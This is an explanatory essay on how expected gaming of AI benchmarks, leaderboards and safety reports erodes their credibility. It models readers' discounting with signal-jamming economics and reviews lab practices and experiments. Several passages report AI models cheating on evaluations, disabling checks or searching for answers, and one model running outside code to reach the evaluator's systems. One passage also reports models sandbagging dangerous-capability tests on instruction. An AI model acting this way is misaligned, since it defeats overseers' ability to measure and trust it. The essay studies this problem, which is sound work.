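# How expected gaming erodes the credibility of AI evaluations and safety claims

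## What evaluation results are used for and how they can be gamed

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. The companies that build the most capable models, usually called labs, publish evaluation results when they release a model, and buyers, investors and regulators act on them. A lab games an evaluation when it tries to raise the result without improving what the test should measure. Economists call it signal jamming when someone secretly tries to distort a result, knowing that the people judging it will allow for distortion. Readers who expect gaming discount the results, and because they usually can't tell who gamed, they discount honest results too.

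### Benchmarks, leaderboards, safety reports and audits

A benchmark is a set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers, which a community of researchers adopts to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato et al., 2025), a review by the European Commission's research service of about 110 critical studies, uses nearly the same definition. MMLU, one of the most influential benchmarks between 2022 and 2024, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right.

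*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how benchmarks work. Benchmark designers split the data in two, let model builders do anything they like with the training part, and rank the models on the test part. This worked well for the image-recognition benchmarks of the 2010s, where a model that ranked high on one dataset tended to rank high on others. It works less well for language models because they train on enormous crawls of the web, and outsiders neither know nor control what data a model has trained on before it is tested.

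A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their results. Some use benchmark scores, but Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023 and became the best known, uses votes. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. A statistical method then turns the votes into one rating per model, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent.

A safety report is a lab's published account of a model's risks, the tests the lab ran and the safeguards it put in place. These reports go by various names, including system cards and risk reports. In an audit, an outside body examines the lab's model, practices or claims. Testing by a government institute is an audit in this broad sense. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*. Its US counterpart is the Center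 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Much of the gaming described below happens during post-training. A lab first trains a base model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. The base model can continue a passage but answers plain questions badly. Post-training turns it into a usable product that follows instructions, works through problems, operates software tools and refuses dangerous requests. In his course lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert says that benchmark numbers drive every post-training decision, from the mix of training data to which version ships. He says labs use evaluations more as a training target than as a way to monitor the model.

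### Who acts on the results

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) lists the groups that rely on evaluations. Engineers use them to find errors and choose between designs, and companies use them to choose a model to build on. Operators and regulators look to them for signs that a system is ready for use and unlikely to fail badly. Researchers use them to get a general picture of what models can do, and journalists use them to report progress to the public.

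Some of these decisions have legal force. Eriksson and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, which gives benchmarks a role in assessing the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, and in deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. Other decisions are financial. Hardt, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes chief executives reciting MMLU scores to shareholders, and stock markets shaken by an underdog's success on reasoning benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how poor scores on a US defence agency's speech benchmark in 1987 contributed to a 25-year loss of interest and funding.

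The stakes of a result are what a lab gains or loses from the conclusions readers draw from it, and labs spend more when the stakes are higher. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get one high score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark.

Expert buyers are already wary of headline scores. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026, the differences in their scores were tiny and, in Lambert's judgement, did not show which one to use, which people found out by using the models. A regulator who has to apply one standard to every lab is less able to rely on that sort of judgement, and most newspaper readers can't rely on it at all.

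### The ways to raise a result

Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers appear in a model's training data. A model that has memorised the answers can score well without the ability being tested. Eriksson and colleagues describe a case from 2023 in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems that Codeforces, a programming contest site, had published before 5 September 2021, but solved none of the easy problems published later.

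A lab can break this rule without meaning to, because test questions circulate on the web and crawlers collect them. Labs search their training data for matching strings of text, but *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures how AI agents take shortcuts, cites earlier work in which such searches missed paraphrased test questions. Lambert and his colleagues found test material in several popular public training sets when they built their own open model. Of 30 models in a 2024 survey that Eriksson and colleagues cite, only 9 came with a report on the overlap between training and test data.

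Suspicion of gaming can damage an evaluation's credibility even when nobody has shown that a lab broke the rules. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and then used it to advertise its o3 model at the end of 2024. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI and the benchmark's maker, Epoch AI, had agreed to keep their partnership secret until that release, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept its promise.

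Training on the test task means preparing a model for a test's format and type of question without using the test's own items. A lab may add exam-style questions to the training data, or choose the data mix that does best on the benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) write in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that this is "not a malpractice", and treat it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Bringing training closer to what users will ask is a large part of making a model useful.

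Drilling a model on problems like those in a test still distorts comparisons. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, gives the example of school-style math word problems. A model that has seen three of them may have to reason its way through the fourth, while a model that has seen ten thousand can solve the next by completing a familiar pattern, and both get the same mark. Some of the gain from drilling is real. Only the part that does not carry over to whatever the reader cares about is inflation, which makes the inflation much harder to identify than a leaked answer key. Labs will also always be tempted to drill their models. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that labs have a clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for building meaningful tests.

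A lab can raise its reported score without any special training by publishing only the best of many runs, because the same model scores slightly differently each time. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Lambert's team measured a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs. If that noise follows a bell curve, a lab that publishes the best of ten runs can expect to report a score about 2.3 points above the model's average.

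*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To see how much a second try could raise a score, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them.

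The leaderboard's operator, Arena, replied that the two scores lay within each other's margin of error. They did, but a lab that can pick the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise. Arena's stronger reply is that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release, which reduces the effect of luck on the score. The two sides also disagree about whether anyone broke a rule. Singh and colleagues, most of whom work for Cohere, a competitor with models on the leaderboard, call the policy undisclosed and say only some companies knew of it. Arena says that it published the policy in March 2024 and that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows. By Arena's account, a lab that does this is using the leaderboard as intended.

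Labs can get a similar effect one step earlier by choosing favourable tests. Lambert reports that labs work to improve on fifty or more evaluations and publish a subset, and that none disclose which public tests they trained towards. Labs also choose the test conditions, such as time limits. Giving GPT-5.2 three to five times as long on a benchmark of computer tasks raised its score by 6 to 15 points. No general rule forbids a lab from choosing its tests or time limits, provided it describes what it did.

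Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that Branford and Kraft quote that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The scores a buyer saw side by side therefore did not all come from one model. Meta had also entered a version on Chatbot Arena that it had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Chatbot Arena's operator said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that its interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". The operator then tightened the policy.

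Finally, the model itself can game an evaluation. Many current evaluations give a model software tools and a long task, and the model may earn the reward in a way the task's designers never intended. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reviews CAISI's old test records and sorts the cases of cheating into two kinds. In solution contamination, the model finds the answer, for instance by searching the internet for a walkthrough. In grader gaming, it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring, for instance by disabling the checks that its program should pass.

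A model may cheat on an evaluation even if its lab never wanted it to. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its stated rules. All five models in its analysis cheated at least some of the time on cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. One task was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model working on it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's systems, and set off a security alert.

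Attempts on this scale do not necessarily inflate the published scores. AISI's staff read the records of its published evaluations by hand and, to the best of their knowledge, have not missed any cheating. Scores from evaluators who do not read the records lack this safeguard.

A model can also distort a test while following all its instructions, if it recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it otherwise would. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, and it matters most for safety results. On tests of dangerous abilities, a low score is the reassuring one, so a model can game them by doing badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to sandbag. The models underperformed on questions about dangerous abilities while maintaining their scores on harmless ones.

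### Three parties and a reader

Three parties can distort a result. The lab decides how to train the model, which tests to run and which numbers to publish. The model can change how it behaves during the test. The auditor, meaning any outside body that tests the model or checks the lab's claims, can choose a lenient test, accept too little access or stop too soon, and may have reason to if it depends on the lab for money or cooperation. Honest auditors also face limits. Eriksson and colleagues note that outsiders who can only send a model questions, without seeing its inner workings, cannot audit it rigorously, and AISI warns that faster release cycles may leave outside evaluators too little time to verify their findings. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), attribute the difficulty to competitive pressures, which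 they say shape both AI models and the tests people use to check them.

The reader is anyone who has to draw a conclusion from the result, whether a buyer, investor, official or member of the public. The reader sees little of what went into that result.

Parents choosing a school are in much the same position. If they believe that every school in town drills pupils on exam technique at the expense of the subject, they can learn little from good marks, even at a school that did no drilling.

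Suppose every school drills its pupils equally, which adds ten points to each school's average mark. Parents who know this can discount each average by ten points and judge every school correctly. The drilling wastes the pupils' time but doesn't mislead the parents.

If one school refuses to drill and earns an honest 70, parents can't tell, so they subtract the usual ten points and treat the score as a 60. That discount may be right for the town as a whole, but it is wrong for this school, which now has a reason to start drilling.

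The problem is worse if schools drill by very different amounts and outsiders can't tell how much each one drills. An average of 80 might then come from an excellent school or from a mediocre one that drills heavily for the exam. Subtracting the typical gain from drilling no longer helps much, so sensible parents ignore the marks and go by something else.

For AI results, these three outcomes (readers correct for gaming, honest reporters lose out, the result becomes uninformative) call for different remedies. If labs game about equally, a better estimate of the typical inflation is enough. That estimate doesn't help a lab that did not game, which needs a way to prove it. If inflation varies widely and readers can't see the variation, someone has to change the test.

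## Modelling a reader who expects gaming

The parents in the school example knew that drilling added ten points, so they subtracted ten. Drilling then no longer misleads anyone, so the schools might as well stop, but each still has a reason to continue. Economists explained why in the 1980s, when they studied managers who want to look talented and companies that want to look profitable. Their reasoning also gives a formula for how far a lab will game a test and how much a sensible reader should subtract.

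### Managers, newcomers and inflated profits

In *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999, first published in 1982), Holmstrom asked whether ambition alone is enough to make managers work. He imagined a manager whose talent is unknown to everyone, including the manager. Employers see the manager's output, which depends on talent, effort and luck, and set next year's wage by how talented they now think the manager is. The manager therefore puts in extra effort, hoping that employers will attribute the results to talent.

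Employers expect this. They work out how hard an ambitious manager will try, subtract what that effort adds to the output and judge talent by what remains. In Holmstrom's words, "the manager cannot fool the market". But the manager can't work less hard either, because employers would still subtract the usual amount from the lower output and conclude that the manager was less talented. Holmstrom compares this to a rat race.

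The economist Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that concern for reputation would make managers work as hard as they should, and Holmstrom found this to be true under some narrow conditions. A manager's extra effort at least produces something. Holmstrom also mentions a case much closer to gaming, in which grades serve only to impress employers. Students still work hard for better grades, but the work produces nothing of value.

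The name comes from a study of business rivalry, Fudenberg and Tirole's (1986) *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation*. In it, a newcomer to a market does not know how profitable it will be and uses its current profits to decide whether to stay. An established rival lowers those profits, for instance by cutting prices, so that the newcomer can't easily tell a poor market from a temporary price war. Here the jammer pushes the result down, as an AI model does when it sandbags on a test of dangerous abilities.

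Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, applied the idea to company profits. He showed that managers can have a reason to inflate profits even when investors are too shrewd to be fooled, which some economists had denied. In his model, managers can raise this year's profit by cutting spending that would have paid off later, such as staff time spent looking after clients. Investors can't distinguish that spending from ordinary running costs, so they can't see the cut, but they expect it and subtract the right amount from the reported profit. A manager who refused to inflate would report a lower profit, and investors would subtract the usual amount from that too.

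The waste can be large. Suppose the discount rate is 10 per cent, managers sell a tenth of their shares each year, and investors give the latest profits half the weight in their forecasts. By Stein's formula, managers will then give up to $1.83 of next year's profit to show one more dollar this year. If they cared only about the company's long-run value, they would give up at most $1.10.

### A worked example

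Suppose that a benchmark score is the sum of three things:

s = q + g + e

Here q is the quality the reader wants to know, g is the inflation that gaming adds, and e is noise from luck in the choice of questions or in the run. Across labs, quality averages 60 with a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of labs lie between 50 and 70. The noise averages zero and has a standard deviation of 5. Quality and noise both follow a bell curve. The reader knows these distributions but sees only the score.

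Consider first a reader who expects no gaming and sees a score of 70. It could come from a lab of quality 65 that was lucky or from a lab of quality 75 that was unlucky. Lucky 65s are more common, because more labs lie near 60. The reader should therefore move only part of the way from 60 towards 70. The right fraction is the reader's weight, β, which is the variance of quality divided by the variance of quality and noise together:

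β = 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8

The best estimate is 60 + 0.8 × 10 = 68. Holmstrom writes the same weight in terms of precision, which is one divided by the variance. The test's precision is 0.04 and the precision of the reader's starting belief is 0.01, so the weight is again 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8.

A reader who expects gaming first subtracts the inflation they expect, which is the discount, and then does the same calculation:

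estimate = 60 + 0.8 × (score − discount − 60)

The lab decides how much to game by comparing gains with costs. Each point of inflation raises the reader's estimate by 0.8. Its cost rises as the lab goes on, because the easy tricks come first. The propensity to game, k, is the lab's gain from being thought better divided by its cost of gaming. Let k be 10 for every lab, and measure costs in points of reputation, so that gaming by g points costs g²/2k in all. One further point then costs about g/10. That is 0.1 for a lab that has added a single point, 0.5 for a lab that has added five and 0.8 for a lab that has added eight. Beyond eight, the lab would pay more than it gains. So every lab chooses

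g = βk = 0.8 × 10 = 8

The reader's discount does not reduce the incentive to game. Whether the reader subtracts nothing or twenty points, one more point on the score still adds 0.8 to the reader's estimate.

The reader can follow the lab's reasoning and so expects an inflation of 8. Once labs game by 8 and readers subtract 8, nobody has a reason to change. Economists call this an equilibrium, in which each party does the best it can given what the others do and correctly expects what they will do.

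The table follows a lab of quality 70 with neither good nor bad luck. The last column is the reader's estimate minus what the lab spent on gaming.

| The reader expects | The lab | Score | Reader's estimate | Estimate minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no gaming | does not game | 70 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| no gaming | games by 8 | 78 | 74.4 | 71.2 |
| gaming of 8 | games by 8 | 78 | 68.0 | 64.8 |
| gaming of 8 | does not game | 70 | 61.6 | 61.6 |

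The lab gains 3.2 points by gaming, whatever the reader expects. The honest world in the first row can't last, because a lab that started to game would rise from 68 to 71.2. Readers would eventually notice that scores had gone up, and everyone would end up in the third row.

A reader in the third row learns as much as a reader in the first, since both put this lab at 68. Subtracting the same 8 points from every score changes no ranking and adds no uncertainty. With or without gaming, the test reduces the variance of the reader's belief about a lab's quality from 100 to 20. The test's informativeness is the share of the initial uncertainty it removes, which here is 80 per cent.

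Gaming therefore leaves each lab worse off by the equivalent of 3.2 points of reputation, because the reader discounts the whole gain. All labs would do better if they all stopped, but the reader can't see who has stopped, so a lab that stopped alone would do worse. Stein compares his managers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best move leaves everyone worse off.

The honest lab fares worst. Its score of 70 is accurate, but the reader takes it for an inflated 62 and reaches a verdict of 61.6. An equally good lab that gamed would get a verdict 6.4 points higher, and a gaming lab of quality 62 would get the same 61.6. The penalty is the 8 points of inflation that readers expect of labs in general, multiplied by the weight of 0.8, so an honest lab of any quality would lose the same 6.4 points.

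Labs can end up in this trap even if readers make no inferences. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a set of English and French language models, also includes a small game-theoretic analysis of contamination. Each developer chooses how much benchmark data to put into training and gains in proportion to how far that amount exceeds the average of the others. Contaminating also carries a risk of detection and some loss of general ability. Depending on how large these drawbacks are, either nobody contaminates or everyone does so to the same degree. If everyone does, no developer is ahead of the average, so none of them gains anything, but they all still face the risk of detection and the loss of general ability.

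### When labs game more

Since inflation equals β times k, a lab games more when readers have more to learn from the score. Holmstrom draws the same conclusion about careers, where young managers have the strongest reason to overwork because employers know least about them and put the most weight on their latest results.

The same holds for an unknown lab. If the reader's uncertainty about the lab has a standard deviation of 20 instead of 10, the weight on the test rises to 0.94 and the lab games by 9.4 points. With a standard deviation of 10, the variance remaining after an AI model has taken one test is 20, so the weight on a second, independent test is 20/45, or 0.44. A lab that cares only about the next verdict would game that second test by 4.4 points and a third by 3.1.

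Gaming should fade as evidence builds up if the ability being judged stays fixed. In Holmstrom's basic model, where talent never changes, effort dwindles to nothing. He also shows that if talent keeps shifting, employers never finish learning about it, and effort settles above zero. AI labs are in this second position. Each new model may be much better or worse than the last, so readers have to start learning again and the reward for gaming returns.

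### What the example takes for granted

The example assumes that every lab has the same propensity to game and that the reader knows what it is. Dropping that assumption changes the result most, as it did for the schools that drilled by very different amounts.

The example also sets no maximum score. Real benchmarks usually end at 100 per cent, so a lab whose model would score 95 without gaming can add at most five points. A reader who subtracts eight points from 100 will underrate the model, and can't distinguish it from slightly weaker models that have also reached 100.

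A lab in the example gains the same amount from every point of reputation. In practice a lab may care mainly about coming first on a leaderboard or passing a regulator's threshold. One more point is then worth a lot to a lab close to either goal and very little to one far below it, so labs with the same costs would game by different amounts.

In the example, gaming also has no effect on a model's quality. In practice, some preparation for a test makes a model more useful, and according to *Gaperon*, heavy contamination may make it less useful.

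The example does not require the lab to know how good its own model is. The model's quality does not affect how much the lab games, so a lab that is unsure of its model's ability games by the same eight points.

The most demanding assumption is that the reader knows the average and spread of quality, the size of the noise and the cost of gaming, and combines them correctly. Experiments are needed to test whether real readers come close to doing this.

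### Whether people game and discount as predicted

Outside researchers can't settle the matter from company accounts because, as Stein points out, managers would cut the kinds of spending that accounts don't reveal. Researchers also seldom know what information employers or investors had when they made a decision, but in a laboratory researchers control that information.

Koch, Morgenstern and Raab (2009), in *Career concerns incentives*, built a small labour market with 84 participants, most of them students. *An experimental test of career concerns* (2004) is an earlier report of the same experiment. They later replaced one session of each treatment with new sessions in London, because a software bug had charged some players the wrong costs.

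The participants played in groups of seven, three as managers and four as firms, for 12 rounds. In each round the computer gave every manager an ability between 0 and 19, which it kept secret even from the manager. The managers then chose an effort between 0 and 19 and paid for it, at a price that rose with each step. Next, the firms bid for the managers. A firm that hired a manager earned that manager's ability minus the wage, so effort was worthless to the firm. Effort was gaming in the strict sense because it raised only the result.

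In half of the groups, ability was hidden and firms saw only the sum of ability and effort. In the other half, firms saw ability as well, so managers had no reason to exert effort. Managers chose an average effort of 6.96 when ability was hidden and 4.17 when it was visible. They chose zero effort 17 per cent of the time when ability was hidden and 40 per cent of the time when it was visible.

People do jam signals when they can gain from it, but the evidence is less clean than the headline comparison suggests. Managers whose ability was visible should have made no effort, yet they made a good deal. Koch and his colleagues attribute this to mistakes whose consequences were too small for the players to notice, since only 11 of the 129 needless efforts led to a loss in that round. We can safely attribute only the difference of about 2.8 points to signal jamming. The theory was also hard to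 contradict, because when ability was hidden, any common effort from 0 to 12 could be an equilibrium.

The firms are the readers in this experiment. After the eighth round, the researchers asked them what ability they would expect behind each possible result, and their average answers were close to the truth. But their wage offers show that they could not separate ability from gaming. When ability was hidden, an extra point of ability raised a wage offer by 0.38 and an extra point of effort raised it by 0.43, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When firms could see ability, an extra point of effort added only 0.02.

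This experiment had no noise, so in theory firms should have given a result a weight of 1, but they gave it less than half that. They had good reason to be cautious, because managers differed widely in how much they gamed, and half of the firms said so when asked. This made a high total more likely to come from a heavy gamer, and firms discounted high totals by more. Given the wages on offer, managers would have earned the most with an effort of 5, and on average they gamed slightly more than that.

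Firms also had to learn to be cautious. Of the offers that managers accepted, 77 per cent lost money for the firm in the first six rounds, compared with 36 per cent in the last six. This was partly because managers took the highest bid, which usually came from the firm that had discounted least. Economists call this the winner's curse, and it can hurt buyers even when the average bidder judges correctly.

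An earlier experiment by Irlenbusch and Sliwka found the opposite pattern, with average effort at 3.56 when ability was hidden and 5.50 when it was visible. The results probably differ because firms in that experiment profited from effort and paid a wage in advance. Managers could therefore repay a generous employer by working harder, and could show this more easily when firms saw effort separately from ability. Koch and colleagues removed that motive to isolate signal jamming. Their evidence therefore applies best to gaming that doesn't help readers at all, such as training on leaked answers, and less well to preparation that also makes a model more useful.

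Readers did much worse in a larger experiment on school grades. Pu, Abel and Carpenter (2026), in *Grade Inflation and the Interpretation of Labor Market Signals*, recruited 926 Americans online to act as hiring managers, about half of whom had taken part in hiring at work. They judged candidates who had sat a 20-question maths test, but saw only letter grades. One group saw nine grades, from C− to A+. A second saw only B−, B and B+, and a third saw only A−, A and A+. A B− in the second group and an A− in the third both meant that the candidate was in the bottom third.

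The researchers disclosed all the grading schemes and explained that they applied to the same candidates. The participants seem to have understood, because the B group and the A group gave nearly identical answers when asked which scores separated one grade from the next. Yet they did not fully correct for the inflation. They estimated that candidates with As had scored 4.3 to 4.6 percentage points higher on the test than candidates with the equivalent Bs, and they offered the candidates with As higher wages.

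Their second mistake was to put too much weight on the grade. The wage was supposed to match a candidate's result on the SAT, the American college entrance test, and the researchers had told participants that their short maths test was only a moderately good guide to it (a correlation of 0.54). By the researchers' benchmark, a careful reader would have put about 25 per cent of the weight on the grade and the rest on what they already believed about the candidates. The participants put 75 per cent on the grade, which is almost what the benchmark yields if one forgets that the test is noisy. They also gave inflated As more weight (73 per cent) than equally informative Bs (57 per cent).

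The two experiments differ most in what readers found out afterwards. Firms in the labour market learned the true ability of everyone they hired and lost money on their mistakes, while the hiring managers got no feedback until the end. Similarly, Pu and colleagues cite studies of real careers in which inflated grades raised graduates' earnings at first, but the advantage faded as employers got to know the workers. A software company that uses an AI model every day gets such feedback quickly, but an official who reads a safety report may get none unless something goes wrong.

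### How practitioners say they read AI benchmarks

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who worked in research, product development or policy and had used AI benchmarks or decided against them. All participants used scores to compare models, but few took a score as an absolute measure of ability. A bad result could end a project, which one engineer called a "hammer blow", but in product and policy work a good result was rarely enough to settle a decision. One software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide against launching one, because of a benchmark. A venture capitalist complained that "public benchmarking has become like propaganda".

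Much of this fits the theory. If all labs inflate their scores by about the same amount, the inflation cancels out when a reader compares two scores, and matters only to a reader who wants to know how good a model is in absolute terms. It also makes sense for a reader who isn't sure how much gaming took place to treat a bad score as stronger evidence than a good one, because gaming can explain only the good score.

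The interviews are nonetheless weak evidence that people discount for gaming in particular. Interviewees mainly complained that benchmark questions had little to do with the work the model would be doing, which would be true even if every score were honest. A reader may give a score little weight because it measures the wrong thing, because it is noisy or because labs inflate it, and people in an interview don't separate these reasons. Academics were far less wary. One doctoral student described the goal as "to just push the number higher", and the leader of an AI team said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published.

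Gaming comes up more directly in newer interviews. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, seven of whom said that companies can game fixed benchmarks. The participants used rankings as what the paper calls "weak priors", to narrow down which models to try. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues. They trusted colleagues more than independent evaluators, and evaluators more than the companies selling the models. Some waited weeks or months before trying a new top-ranked model, by which time others had used it.

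All eight interviewees preferred rankings based on human votes, such as Chatbot Arena's, to fixed tests, although five knew that people can manipulate votes. Eight people are too few to represent a profession, and five of them had barely heard of leaderboards before the study. Both sets of interviews also record what people say they do, which may differ from what they actually do. Participants in the grading experiment understood the schemes and still favoured the As, so a reader who says they distrust scores may be more impressed by a high one than they realise.

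### Discounting too little or too much

A reader can subtract the wrong number of points or give the score the wrong weight, and the consequences are quite different.

Suppose that labs inflate their scores by 8 points but the reader subtracts only 3. The reader now estimates the lab of quality 70 at 72 instead of 68, and every other lab's estimate also rises by four points. Someone choosing between labs would make the same choice, because the order stays the same. But a regulator who requires a quality of 71 would wrongly pass this lab, and the public would overestimate how capable AI is in general.

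If the reader subtracts 12, the gaming lab drops to 64.8 and an honest lab of the same quality to 58.4. Subtracting more does not discourage gaming in this model, because labs respond to the weight and ignore the discount. A reader who grows more suspicious and only subtracts more will therefore punish honest labs harder, while the others still game by 8 points.

The weight readers give a score does affect how much labs inflate it. Readers who forget about noise, as the hiring managers seem to have done, give the score a weight of 1. Labs then inflate it by 10 points, wasting more effort than they would at a lower weight. Even if readers expect this and subtract all 10 points, their typical error rises from 4.5 points to 5, because they treat all luck as quality.

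Readers who treat scores as weak evidence err in the other direction. When they give scores a weight of 0.3, labs game by only 3 points and spend very little on it. But the readers' typical error grows to about 7 points, because they stay close to their starting belief that every lab is average. They can make up for this only if they have better evidence, such as their own tests or the judgment of colleagues they trust.

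A lab faces sceptical and trusting readers at once. Suppose half the readers expect gaming and give the score a weight of 0.3, while the other half take it at face value, with a weight of 1. A lab that cares equally about both groups responds to the average weight of 0.65 and games by 6.5 points. The sceptics must then subtract 6.5 points, although labs would game by only 3 if all readers were sceptics. The trusting readers subtract nothing and overrate every lab that games. An honest lab loses with both groups, because the trusting readers compare its score with its rivals' inflated ones and the sceptics subtract points it never added.

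## Finding out whether a gamed result still carries information

In the worked example, a careful reader lost no information to gaming, because they could subtract the same eight points from every score. This works only if labs game by about the same amount and their scores have room to rise. If either condition fails, even the most careful reader loses information that adjusting the scores can't recover.

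### When labs game by different amounts

Fischer and Verrecchia, two accounting researchers, modelled this problem in 2000, and Nguyen's *Reporting Bias* (2015) works through their model step by step. In the model, a manager reports a company's earnings and can inflate them at a cost. Investors know how much managers gain on average from a higher share price and how widely that gain varies, but not how much this manager stands to gain. They can therefore subtract the average inflation, but if this manager inflated earnings by more or less than that, they can't tell the difference from luck.

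Labs differ in the same way, since one may badly need a good launch to raise money while another can afford to be scrupulous. In the worked example every lab had a propensity to game, k, of 10. Now let k vary between labs, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, and suppose it has nothing to do with quality. The reader's weight becomes

β = 100 / (125 + β² × variance of k)

As before, 125 is the combined variance of quality and noise. The new term is the variance of inflation, which differs between labs because each one still games by β times its own k.

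The weight appears on both sides of the equation because readers and labs react to each other. Suppose readers start with the old weight of 0.8. Inflation then has a standard deviation of 8 points, which makes scores less reliable and lowers the best weight to 100/189, or 0.53. At 0.53, labs game less, scores become more reliable, and the best weight rises to 0.65. The swings get smaller, and the weight settles at 0.61.

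Informativeness falls from 80 to 61 per cent. Nguyen shows that the share of uncertainty that remains in this model is always 1 − β, so informativeness equals the weight, β.

Three labs with the same quality of 70 and average luck get different scores if they game to different degrees. The lab that never games scores 70, one with a k of 10 scores 76, and one with a k of 20 scores 82. Allowing for the average inflation of 6.1 points, the reader estimates their quality at 62.4, 66.1 and 69.9. Gaming changed no rankings when every lab gamed equally, but here a weaker lab, with a quality of 62 and a k of 20, is estimated at 65.0 and ranks above the lab that never games.

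Higher stakes make this worse. If a good result becomes three times as valuable, every lab's k triples, and so does the spread between labs.

| Propensity to game (k) | Weight and informativeness | Average inflation | Share of the variance in scores due to gaming | Chance that the higher scorer of two labs is the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for every lab | 0.80 | 8.0 | 0% | 85% |
| average 10, standard deviation 10 | 0.61 | 6.1 | 23% | 79% |
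| stakes tripled: average 30, standard deviation 30 | 0.39 | 11.6 | 52% | 71% |
| stakes ten times as high: average 100, standard deviation 100 | 0.20 | 19.6 | 75% | 65% |

The weight approaches zero as stakes keep growing, while labs spend more and more on gaming. At ten times the stakes, the test has lost more than half of its advantage over a coin toss, which would pick the better of two labs half the time.

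In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) prove a general version of this result. They call what someone would do if nobody were judging them the "natural action", and they define "gaming ability" as how easily a person can improve on it. People differ in both, but observers see only one number. As the stakes rise, that number becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about the natural action. In the table, once the stakes have tripled, gaming accounts for more of the variation in scores than quality does.

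In their slides, Frankel and Kartik (2020) list what can make gaming ability vary: skill at manipulation, the private gain from a better result, and willingness to cheat. Readers might be able to guess a lab's gain from its finances, but they would find its skill and willingness to cheat much harder to observe.

In the example, k follows a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, so about one lab in six has a negative k and would deliberately lower its own score. Fischer and Verrecchia allow for this because some managers want a lower share price. Few labs want a worse score on an ordinary benchmark, though some might on a test of dangerous abilities. The result doesn't depend on these labs. If half of all labs never gamed and the other half had a k of 20, the average and the spread would be the same, and so would the best weight for a reader who uses this kind of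 formula.

### Who gains when readers can't tell

When every lab gamed equally, they would all have been better off if they had all stopped, but this is no longer true when some labs have a stronger motive to game than others. By Fischer and Verrecchia's formula, a manager gains from being able to inflate earnings if his motive to do so is more than twice the average, because investors subtract only the average inflation. In the example, among labs of average quality, one with a k of 30 ends up 1.9 points ahead after subtracting the effort it puts into gaming. One with a k of 10 ends up 1.9 points behind, and an honest lab 3.8 points behind. The heaviest gamers would therefore oppose a proposal for cleaner tests.

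Telling readers more about each lab's motives makes scores more informative but also increases inflation. If readers knew every lab's k exactly, they could subtract the right amount from each score, and informativeness would return to 80 per cent. But because they would then trust scores more, average inflation would rise from 6.1 to 8 points. *How Much Does The Market Know* (2019), a study of financial misreporting, describes the same pattern. Managers inflate more when investors know more about their motives, because share prices then respond more strongly to the report. They inflate less when investors know more about the company itself, because the report then matters less. Readers who want information should accept the higher inflation, but those who mainly want labs to stop wasting effort may not.

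How much information readers lose depends on how widely gaming varies, which can't be derived from the model. Investors may lose little from companies' earnings reports. Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues conclude from a large sample that investors are only slightly uncertain about managers' reporting aims, and that managers manipulate earnings less than the academic literature suggests. But companies' accounts are subject to audits and legal penalties, which don't apply to most of the benchmark scores that labs publish. In Koch and colleagues' experiment, which also had neither, managers gamed by very different amounts. For AI, the best guide is the measured variation in score inflation between models, which the next section covers.

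### Why a wider audience can learn less

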